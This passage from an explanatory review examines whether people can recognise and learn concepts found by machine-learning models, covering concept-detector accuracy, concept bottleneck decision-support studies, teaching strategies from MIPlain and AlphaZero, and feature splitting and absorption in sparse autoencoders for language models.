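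## Whether people recognise and can name the concepts used

Participants in the railway studies had to work out each concept from five pictures. Most explanations name their concepts instead, but a name is useful only if the model detects the named thing and readers can find it themselves. Concepts that a machine struggles to detect can be obvious to people, so researchers have to test machine detection and human recognition separately. In tests, people recognised some automatically discovered concepts much more easily than others. Six named concepts seem to have helped people tell two kinds of sparrow apart, perhaps partly because the list taught them what to look for.

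### What a machine can detect

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured machine learnability, meaning how accurately a simple classifier can detect a concept. They ran photographs through a network already trained on other images, then fitted a logistic regression to the network's activations for each concept, such as "toilet".

Each detector's score was its average precision. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that contain the concept. A lenient detector flags more photographs than a strict one but makes more mistakes, so average precision combines the precision at all settings from strict to lenient.

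Rare concepts are at a disadvantage, because there are more photographs without them that could set off a false alarm. Normalised average precision corrects for this by treating all concepts as equally common. If a concept appears in a share r of the photographs, and the detector flags a share t of those photographs and a share f of the rest, then

precision = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

The researchers set r to 1/365 for the scene photographs and 1/200 for the birds, to match the number of classes. The scene concepts came from Broden, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled objects, parts, colours and textures.

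| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts and scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes and bird classes | 2.3% | 65.9% |

These percentages make the concept detectors look worse than they would be in practice. In the bird photographs that *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* used to train its concept detectors, 37% of the birds had a white throat. If a detector flagged 80% of the birds with white throats and 10% of the others, 82% of the birds it flagged in those photographs would have white throats. If only 1 in 200 birds had a white throat (r = 1/200), that share would fall to 4%.

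The detectors also look more accurate on a different measure. For 32 of the more common scene concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated how often a detector scores a photograph with the concept higher than one without it. The average was 92% on one collection and 88% on another.

The comparison with classes is also somewhat uneven, because the class scores came from networks trained specifically to recognise those classes, while some concept detectors learned from little more than ten positive examples. Using the scene network's own features made no significant difference, but those features don't make up for a shortage of examples.

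### Why would a bathroom be easier to detect than a toilet?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined the five most important concepts in the explanation of each of ten randomly chosen scenes. The explanations came from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concepts, plus a remainder. Of the 50 concepts, 36 were harder to detect than the scene they explained, including all five for "bathroom".

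| | Bathroom | Toilet | Shower | Countertop | Bathtub | Screen door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised average precision | 43.3% | 39.9% | 18.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 9.6% |

The explanation suggests that the model identifies a bathroom by first finding a toilet or a bathtub. But a model that relied on finding a toilet shouldn't recognise bathrooms more reliably than toilets. The model may instead respond to something missing from the list, such as tiles or the layout of the room. Toilets could still receive a large weight because they usually appear in photographs of bathrooms.

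An explanation can be correct even if its concepts are harder to learn than the class, because several unreliable detectors can together make a reliable one. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and when they recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. Suppose a model has five detectors that each respond to 60% of bathrooms and 5% of other scenes, and that their errors are independent. With r at 1/365, a single detector identifies bathrooms with a precision of only 3%. If the model requires at least three of the five to respond, it identifies 68% of bathrooms with a precision of 62%. It would then be using exactly the concepts in the explanation, even though each is harder to detect than the class. The low scores are a reason to suspect the "bathroom" explanation,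 but they don't prove it wrong.

The recommendation could also make explanations less sensible. Of the five concepts for "art gallery", only "binder" was easier to detect than the scene, so a designer who followed the recommendation would drop "painting", "drawing", "frame" and "sculpture". For an indoor store, the designer would keep only "shanties".

None of this shows that people find the concepts hard. A toilet that is hard for a simple classifier to detect may be obvious to anyone who looks at the photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the concepts can be hard for people too, but their evidence is the fall in recall on longer lists. They didn't report recall for each concept, so we can't tell whether the same concepts are hard for people and classifiers.

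### Testing concepts that have no names

Some methods discover concepts without a list of labels. They look for groups of images or image regions that the model represents similarly, and readers see examples from each group. Researchers can use an intruder test to find out whether a group means anything to people. Participants see several pictures from one concept and one from elsewhere, and pick the one that doesn't belong. In a naming test, participants describe the concept in a word or two, and researchers check how similar the descriptions are.

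A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Someone may spot an intruder because of a detail that has nothing to do with the concept. People may also agree on a name, such as "zebra", that fits every other concept in the explanation just as well.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) combined naming with a matching task to compare their method, HU-MCD, with two earlier ones, ACE and MCD. HU-MCD cuts photographs into regions with a tool trained on outlines drawn by people, then groups the regions that the classifier represents similarly. ACE also groups regions, but it crops and resizes them and fills in the background with a plain colour, which can distort the classifier's response. MCD processes whole photographs and marks concepts as blocky patches that may not follow the outlines of objects.

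The 41 participants answered 15 questions each, covering five classes and all three methods. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, along with five possible concepts from the same class, such as "zebra". Participants chose the concept that the region belonged to. They could select up to three if they were unsure, or none. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

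| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The researchers calculated similarity from numerical representations of word meanings, with higher values for closer meanings. People could recognise about half of MCD's concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were also almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that many of MCD's concepts for a class looked alike. A list of such concepts would be longer than necessary because several entries would mean the same thing to the reader.

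HU-MCD did much better than ACE, with 144 correct answers out of 205 compared with 88, but the absolute figures are harder to interpret. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20%, the rate they expected from guessing, which raises the averages. They also don't explain how they scored answers with more than one selection. Someone who picked three of the five concepts at random would include the right one 60% of the time.

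The test also used fewer concepts than a full explanation would contain. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports between 11 concepts (for "airliner") and 20 (for "police van") per class. By the method's own completeness measure, each class's concepts together covered 65% to 79% of what the classifier uses to identify that class. Matching a region to one of 20 concepts would probably be harder than matching it to one of five.

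The paper calls the matching score "prediction accuracy", but participants never predicted the classifier's output, so the task was not forward simulation. Recognising the concepts may still help people spot a flaw in the model. One of the concepts HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was a human hand, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs. A reader who recognises the hand can ask whether the model would still identify the frog in a photograph without one.

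### The intruder test with 72 people

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, compared their own method, LCBM, with an earlier one called BotCL. Both train a classifier that discovers its own concepts. The 72 participants each answered 18 questions, half about each method, divided into three tasks:

- **Intruder:** find the one picture out of five that doesn't belong to the concept.
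- **Completion:** look at four pictures of a concept and choose another that belongs with them.
- **Naming:** describe a set of pictures in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

LCBM's largest advantages were 25 percentage points on the intruder task, 64 points on the completion task, and 0.35 in the similarity of the names people gave. Its typical advantage was probably smaller.

In the paper's example of an intruder question, people could pick the right picture either because it was the only bird or because it was the only animal with black colouring. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which property a participant had in mind. The completion example is more informative because all four pictures show coral, and participants have to find the coral among pictures from other concepts.

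The concepts LCBM discovered were often broad. One group contained flowers and plants, another long, thin objects, and another animals on light backgrounds. People may find such groups easy to name, but the names don't fully describe what the classifier uses. When a concept is present, LCBM also gives the classifier 128 numbers that describe it in more detail, and these numbers determine how much weight the concept gets in each photograph. With only 30 concepts for 200 classes, LCBM labelled 57.8% of images correctly, about the same as an unrestricted network (57.6%). Much of that accuracy may come from the extra numbers, and a participant can name "flowers and plants" correctly without knowing which details of the flower they encode.

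### Six named concepts for emails and sparrows

Named concepts spare readers this guesswork, but people may still disagree about whether a concept is present. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* reports two studies in which people made decisions with help from a bottleneck model. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow.

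Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. One group had no help, and another saw only the model's answer. A third group saw the answer and six concepts, with the ones the model had detected highlighted. The fourth group could also click a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the answer changed.

The email concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", defined as an informational, procedural, technical or organisational style. The sparrow concepts were visible features such as a white throat or a striped chest. When two of the researchers independently marked the concepts in the test items, they agreed on 90% of judgements for the birds and 74% for the emails. Two people who each ticked half the boxes at random would agree 50% of the time, so 74% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Participants, who hadn't written the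 definitions, may have agreed less.

The model's detectors did about equally well on the clearer and less clear concepts. On a measure that combines precision and the share of present concepts found, their average score over the six concepts was 0.63 for emails and 0.62 for birds. The comparison is rough because the labels for the two collections came from different processes, but it is another reason not to judge how clear a concept is to people by how well a machine learns it.

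| Correct classifications | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could switch | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. But when the model was wrong, people who saw concepts were right on 68% of the emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047).

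For the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, while the group that saw only the model's answer did not. This doesn't show that the concepts added anything to the answer, because the difference between 82% with concepts and 79% with the answer alone was far from significant. A rough calculation puts the effect of adding concepts between 3 points worse and 9 points better.

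People who saw the concepts also had an advantage unrelated to the model's detections. Their instructions described all six features, with pictures for the birds, and stated which answer each feature suggested. The other groups saw only three example photographs of each species. A participant could learn from the instructions that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow, then ignore what the model had detected. Ruling this out would have required a group that received the list of features but no help from the model.

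### Who used the switches?

In the sparrow study, 30 of the 86 people who could switch concepts never did. Across the whole group, people switched 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. If those who never switched a concept saw about as many wrong detections as the others, the others corrected about half of the wrong detections they saw. In the email study, 31 of 87 people never switched a concept, and the whole group switched 22% of the wrong detections and 9% of the correct ones. People therefore seem to have been better at telling correct detections from wrong ones when the concepts were easier to see.

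Some of the wrong detections may have come from the names. The researchers changed several labels to make them easier to understand, but a clearer label can be a less accurate description of what the model detects. "Yellow nape" became "yellow eyebrow", and "brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft or raised group of feathers. A detector trained to find brown crowns could correctly find one on a bird without a tuft, and a participant looking for a tuft would then see an error.

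Leaving out the 30 people who never used the switches raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But people who used the switches may have been more careful to begin with. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because leaving out the same kind of participant in the email study did not improve accuracy comparably. However, the statistical model in their supplementary tables shows that leaving these people out raised the odds of a correct answer by about 24% for emails and 36% for sparrows. More careful participants could therefore account for much of the difference.

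The comparison of individual items is slightly better evidence that clear concepts matter. With sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they switched at least one concept and 79% when they switched none (p < 0.001). With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Careful participants could still account for part of the sparrow result, but then we might expect some of the same advantage with emails.

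The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without help. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

### Few unclear concepts or many clear ones?

A designer may have to choose between a short list of vague concepts and a longer list of clear ones. The number and clarity of concepts could interact, as in this invented example. Each concept points to one of two birds, and people choose the bird that most of their judgements favour. The judgements are independent and equally informative. With three concepts, people judge a clear concept correctly 90% of the time and an unclear one 70% of the time. With nine, they are less careful, and these figures fall to 80% and 60%.

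| List | Each concept judged correctly | Right bird chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unclear concepts | 70% | 78% |
| 9 unclear concepts | 60% | 73% |
| 3 clear concepts | 90% | 97% |
| 9 clear concepts | 80% | 98% |

With these numbers, the short unclear list does much worse than the long clear one. Adding clear concepts helps slightly, but adding unclear ones does harm. The short clear list is almost as good as the long one and takes less time to read, so a designer who can find three clear concepts has little reason to add six more. Real concepts are more complicated, because some are more informative than others and people's mistakes may not be independent.

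None of these studies separates the effect of the number of concepts from the effect of their clarity. Ramaswamy and colleagues' longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues showed five concepts per question for every method, so their results concern recognisability but not number. The email and sparrow studies both used six concepts, but the sparrow study, which had the clearer concepts, also had a less familiar task, pictures instead of text, and a less accurate model (81% against 92%).

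The sparrow task could be adapted to test the number of features and their clarity separately. Researchers could first ask people to mark a large set of features in the photographs and measure how well they agree. They could then compare short and long lists of clear and unclear features, keeping the birds the same and choosing features that are equally useful for telling the species apart. The features that the original researchers rejected as too subjective would suit the unclear lists.

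## Teaching people concepts found by machines

The instructions in the sparrow study may have taught some participants to look for features they had never noticed, such as a striped chest. A strategy that a machine has worked out for itself may be much harder to teach than a visible feature. Two lines of experiments used games to test this. In the first, explanations of a machine-learned strategy helped people when the rule was short and harmed their play when it was long. In the second, four chess grandmasters found more of the moves chosen by AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, after studying its solutions to other puzzles. The chess experiment had no control group, so it is uncertain what the grandmasters learned.

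### Noughts and crosses in disguise

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) first tested their explanations using noughts and crosses. They found no consistent effect among university students, middle-school pupils and Mechanical Turk workers. They suspected that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

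They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which nine territories lie on three islands and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The territories correspond to the squares of noughts and crosses, and the winning sets correspond to its lines, but few people would recognise the original game.

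A program called MIPlain learned to win by playing, and expressed its strategy as logical rules. The rules depend on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In words, they are:

- **Win in one move:** complete a line.
- **Win in two moves:** make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Win in three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent's reply leaves you with no pairs but able to win in two.

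The second rule is easy to follow on an ordinary board. Suppose X has the top-left and bottom-right corners, O has the centre and the top-right corner, and it is X's turn. Taking the bottom-left corner blocks O's diagonal and gives X pairs in the left column and the bottom row, only one of which O can stop.

As an example of the third rule, suppose X has the top-left corner and O has the square to its right. X takes the bottom-left corner, which forces O to block the left column. X then takes the centre and has two marks on each diagonal, which is a win in two.

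### Where the explanations helped

Participants first chose moves in 15 positions, five for each rule. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves in each, and finally played rotated or flipped versions of the first 15. Everyone learned what a pair is and found out during training which move was correct. Only one group also received explanations, in words and pictures, of why the right move satisfied the rule and the wrong one did not. The experiment therefore measures what explanations add to practice and feedback.

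The main analysis covered 58 of 90 Mechanical Turk workers, 29 who received explanations and 29 who did not. Ai and colleagues kept only people with middling scores on the first test, so that strong players would not hide an improvement. On two-move positions, the group that received explanations did better afterwards than the group that did not (p = 0.028). On one-move positions, the explanations made no difference. On three-move positions, the two groups started with similar scores, but the scores of those who received explanations fell (p = 0.005).

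The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because there are three kinds of position to compare, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. A second sample, of students, is too small to settle the question, since the analysis included seven people with explanations and two without.

The researchers also asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves. An answer counted as high quality if it mentioned all the relevant ideas in the right order, or explained how they caused the win. For two-move positions, 2 of 37 answers from Mechanical Turk workers with explanations met this standard, compared with 1 of 33 from those without. This is a difference of about one answer, though the researchers treat it as support for the explanations. Among students, the figures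 were 9 of 23 with explanations and 1 of 9 without, again from very few people. No one in any group gave a high-quality answer for three-move positions.

These answers probably understate what the workers knew, because the questions focused on moves they had got wrong or hesitated over. Still, most workers couldn't state the two-move rule when the researchers asked about it, even though the explanations had apparently improved their play in such positions.

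### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two bounds, one on how hard it is to learn and the other on how hard it is to use. They measure its effect as

E = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The first bound treats learning as a search through possible sets of rules. If a group of people can comprehend at most n clauses (single if-then statements), the largest search they can manage is

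B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n),

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic ideas available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. If S is the set of possible rule sets from which the explanation comes, the conjecture is that E < 0 whenever |S| > B. In other words, an explanation that requires too large a search does harm.

The Island Game has four templates, two basic ideas (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per clause. Each additional clause therefore multiplies the number of possible rule sets by 4 × 2³ = 32.

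| Clauses | Possible rule sets |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

The two-move rule has two clauses, and the three-move rule has seven when written out in full. The researchers estimated from the participants' written answers that the Mechanical Turk workers could manage two clauses and the students four, so the three-move rule exceeds both limits. The large values of |S| and B add little here, because when m, p and j are fixed, comparing |S| with B is the same as comparing the number of clauses with n.

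The second bound concerns the effort of applying a rule. The cost of a rule is the total of everything a person has to keep track of while using it. A board costs 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. Looking for a legal move then costs 12, writing down the move with the resulting board costs 21, and recording that the search succeeded costs 1, for a total of 34. The conjecture is that

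E ≤ 0 if the cost of using the explanation ≥ the cost of solving the problem with the fewest basic ideas.

This would explain why the one-move rule, "complete a line", made no difference. People would try that anyway. The two-move rule saves effort because people can count pairs instead of checking each reply the opponent could make. So a named concept can reduce work, although names slowed people down in the alien experiments. But since both groups learned about pairs, the results don't show how much the name itself contributed.

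The experiment is a somewhat circular test of the first bound, because the researchers estimated n largely from descriptions of three-move strategies and then used it to explain why people did badly on three-move positions. A fair test would estimate n on one game and predict the results on another. With only three rules, many other explanations would also fit, including the simple one that people find three-move problems confusing.

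The most plausible explanation for the harm, which the researchers also give, is that people learned only part of the rule. In the earlier three-move example, someone who remembers just "make one pair" might take the bottom-right corner instead of the bottom-left. O then blocks in the centre, making a pair in the middle column that X has to block. Someone who had never heard the rule might have looked further ahead. If so, shortening the explanation to its first clause would make things worse, and teaching the rule in stages would work better.

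### Merging before sorting

The same group later tested teaching in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to order objects by weight using a balance scale. One lesson covered merging, which combines two rows of fruit that are already in order, and the other covered sorting, which starts with a jumbled row. Some people learned merging first and others sorting first, with or without explanations generated from machine-learned rules.

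A person can sort a long row of items by merging short sorted rows, a procedure called merge sort. To merge two rows, the person compares the first item in each, takes the lighter, and repeats until one row is empty, then adds whatever is left. For the weights 6, 2, 5 and 3, merging single items gives the rows (2, 6) and (3, 5), and merging those gives (2, 3, 5, 6).

People understood more when they learned the simpler concept first. This order also led some of them to rediscover divide-and-conquer strategies, which split a problem into smaller ones. Those who also saw explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

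Ai and colleagues think that the first lesson reduces the number of possibilities people have to consider in the second. We can use the formula from the Island Game to estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose an invented strategy needs six clauses and three basic ideas, again with four templates and at most two conditions per clause. Someone who learns it all at once faces 4⁶ × 3¹⁸, or about 1.6 trillion, possible rule sets. If the first lesson covers three clauses and turns them into a new basic idea, there are about 1.3 million possible rule sets in that lesson and 16.8 million in the next. This is a reason to expect that two short lessons will be easier than one long one, although nobody consciously searches through millions of rule sets.

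The effect of order is hard to separate from the effect of practice, since anyone who sorts second has already spent time with the scale. The paper also claims only that, for some tasks, the order matters and explanations of the first stage help with the second, not that every concept benefits from being split up. The stages also have to suit the subject. People can practise merging as a complete skill before they know what it is for, but half of the three-move rule is bad advice on its own.

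### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

MIPlain's strategy was already written as rules, which the researchers could translate into English. AlphaZero's knowledge is spread across the numbers inside a neural network, so researchers must find a concept there before they can teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the same project, so it is not an independent test.

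The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another person or machine solve a task. A concept doesn't need a name like "bed" or "wing". The paper represents each concept as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each number in a layer of the network.

The search starts with positions where two versions of AlphaZero choose different moves. The stronger version is rated 75 points higher on chess's standard Elo scale, which means it should score about 61% against the weaker one. These positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training.

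AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and one it considered worse, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. They then looked for the vector v that minimises

Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

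Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal numbers in the better and worse continuations. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, giving a score for how strongly the concept is present. The better continuation must score at least as high as the worse one throughout. Minimising the sum pushes most of the vector's entries to zero, much as bottleneck models use short concept lists. When a plan works by avoiding something, the researchers reverse the inequality.

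The invented example below has only three internal numbers. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so in the example the better continuation must score at least 1 higher than the worse one.

| Step | Better continuation | Worse continuation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the better continuation an advantage of exactly 1 at both steps. It uses only the first number, because that number separates the continuations most efficiently. In practice, the researchers added more inequalities by comparing the preferred continuation with worse ones that branched off at later moves.

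The researchers searched two of AlphaZero's layers, one of which has 16,384 internal numbers. In a sample of 17,184 positions, that layer's numbers varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. This suggested that the layer might contain ideas missing from human play. But with so many numbers, a vector can easily separate a few continuations without representing anything useful, so most of the work is discarding bad candidate vectors.

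### Which concepts were worth teaching?

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from. This test is stricter than machine learnability, which only requires detecting a concept, because the student network has to choose better moves.

For each concept, the researchers collected example positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's preferred continuation. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess competently but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because training on any of a stronger player's games might help. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

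The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns typical of human games, and again from the same number of patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero patterns.

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

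A high score means that a concept is easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's games than human ones. A grandmaster may still have thought of the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and could be new mainly in how AlphaZero combines those familiar concepts or where it applies them.

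In one example, the grandmaster put the bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved it back to that square. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose the game.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were four current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they attempted four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they attempted four new puzzles per concept, though one player's final test had one puzzle fewer. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

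| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but two of them by only one or two puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve about 6% of the time. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. A split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

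Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But given the total gain of 11 puzzles and the published split between rises and falls, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would still be significant at 0.32 (p ≈ 0.02), but not at 0.39 or more. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

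### What did the grandmasters learn?

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the 13 concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might conclude that the answer is usually a quiet, odd-looking move and look for moves like that. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for top players, who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That may be true in their own games, but these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first, so they had plenty to learn about the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play.

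The way the puzzles were presented also suggests that the players learned a general lesson. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, so they had to work out what a few positions in the set had in common. Even the researchers found this difficult. They describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say it is unclear exactly what the two example puzzles for the bishop-move concept share. A player who improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on that concept may have understood it or solved two puzzles for unrelated reasons.

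The experiment with networks gives another reason for doubt. Student networks trained on a concept's prototypes improved on other examples of the concept, but they also improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did. The networks therefore learned something generally useful from the prototypes, and people could have done the same.

A future study could add the missing control group by using the same design the researchers used for the networks. Half the players would study AlphaZero's solutions for one concept and half for another, and everyone would then solve new puzzles for both. If players improved only on the concept they had studied, that would be good evidence that they had learned it. If they improved equally on both, that would suggest they had learned something general about AlphaZero's style. There are too few world champions for a large experiment,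 but there are enough strong club players, though they might need more explanation than solved puzzles.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment that does have a control group. It compares chains of learners that include an AI with human-only chains, on a task with a counterintuitive strategy. It tests whether the first people to learn from the AI outperform their counterparts in the human-only chains, and whether the last generation still does. It also measures how often people describe the strategy in their own words. The scores in the Island Game and the chess study don't show whether people can explain what they learned, because someone can find the right move without being able to say why it is right.

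## Splitting and grouping features of language models

The chess researchers searched AlphaZero for one concept at a time, but researchers who study language models often extract thousands or millions of candidate concepts at once, after choosing the number in advance. A small set might have one concept for a whole kind of text, while a larger set has several narrower ones. The larger set captures more of what the model does, but it gives readers more concepts to combine and can make the broad ones unreliable. No controlled experiment appears to have tested which size people understand best.

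### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, one from each of its neurons. A single neuron often has no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

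They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as a sum of more meaningful parts, called features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of activations and b is a constant. Each feature has a fixed direction dᵢ, a pattern of activations scaled to length 1, and a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The first half of the autoencoder calculates the strengths from x, and the second half adds up the directions, each multiplied by its strength, and b to rebuild x. Training reduces the total of the error in the rebuilt activations and a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty leaves most features inactive on any one token. Bottleneck models use the same kind of penalty to shorten concept lists.

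The full set of features is called the dictionary. Features come without names, so researchers label a feature by reading passages where it is active and checking which next tokens it makes more likely.

Dictionary size affects granularity because a small dictionary has few features, so each must capture a pattern that helps reconstruct many tokens. A larger dictionary also has room for narrow patterns, and the sparsity penalty favors them because one feature that fits a token closely usually incurs a smaller penalty than several that each fit part of it.

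### One feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of 512 neurons. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Features in the dictionary | Features for base64 text |
|---|---|
| 512 | one, active on all of it |
| 4,096 | three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text |
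| 16,384 | many more |

In this example of feature splitting, the narrower features showed that the model distinguishes between kinds of base64, which the broad feature had hidden. For example, the digit feature makes the model less likely to predict another digit next. This is useful because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is never followed by another digit.

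But readers also need to know more to understand the narrower features. The researchers found no obvious rule for the third feature until they noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Someone who doesn't know how base64 works could use the label "base64" but would learn little from the narrower label, like the novice who can't tell which feathers are the secondaries.

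In one of the larger dictionaries, splitting produced over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The features don't form a simple hierarchy, because some merge as others split.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarises a larger, ideal set of features. If so, the exact size would matter less than it seems. Later work only partly supports this. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues cite a study in which researchers doubled the size of a dictionary. About a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts, and the rest resembled features from the smaller one. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* also reports a mixture of similar and entirely new features. A small dictionary therefore leaves out some concepts as well as merging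 others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Near-duplicates and missing cases

A reader who looks up the features active on a sentence may find several that seem to mean the same thing. Splitting is one cause of these near-duplicates. Another can be too high a k, the set number of features that some autoencoders allow to be active at once. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether autoencoders find the same features each time, describes tests in which the true features were known. When k was larger than the number of true features present, the autoencoder could recover all of them but could also learn near-duplicates. When k was too small, it merged or missed some true features. A designer who sees many duplicates could therefore try a lower k before shrinking the dictionary.

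Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the word "short", which starts with S. Suppose the model represents "short" and "starts with S" as two perpendicular patterns of length 1. On the token "short", both are present, and the autoencoder has two ways to rebuild the activations exactly.

| | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Penalty |
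|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second row, the "short" feature points along the sum of the two patterns, which has a length of √2 ≈ 1.41. This arrangement gives a lower loss, so training favours it. The broad feature still activates on other S-words, but it now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature detected words starting with S fairly well but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the direction for S, but it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main feature normally did. When the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer had a significant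 effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

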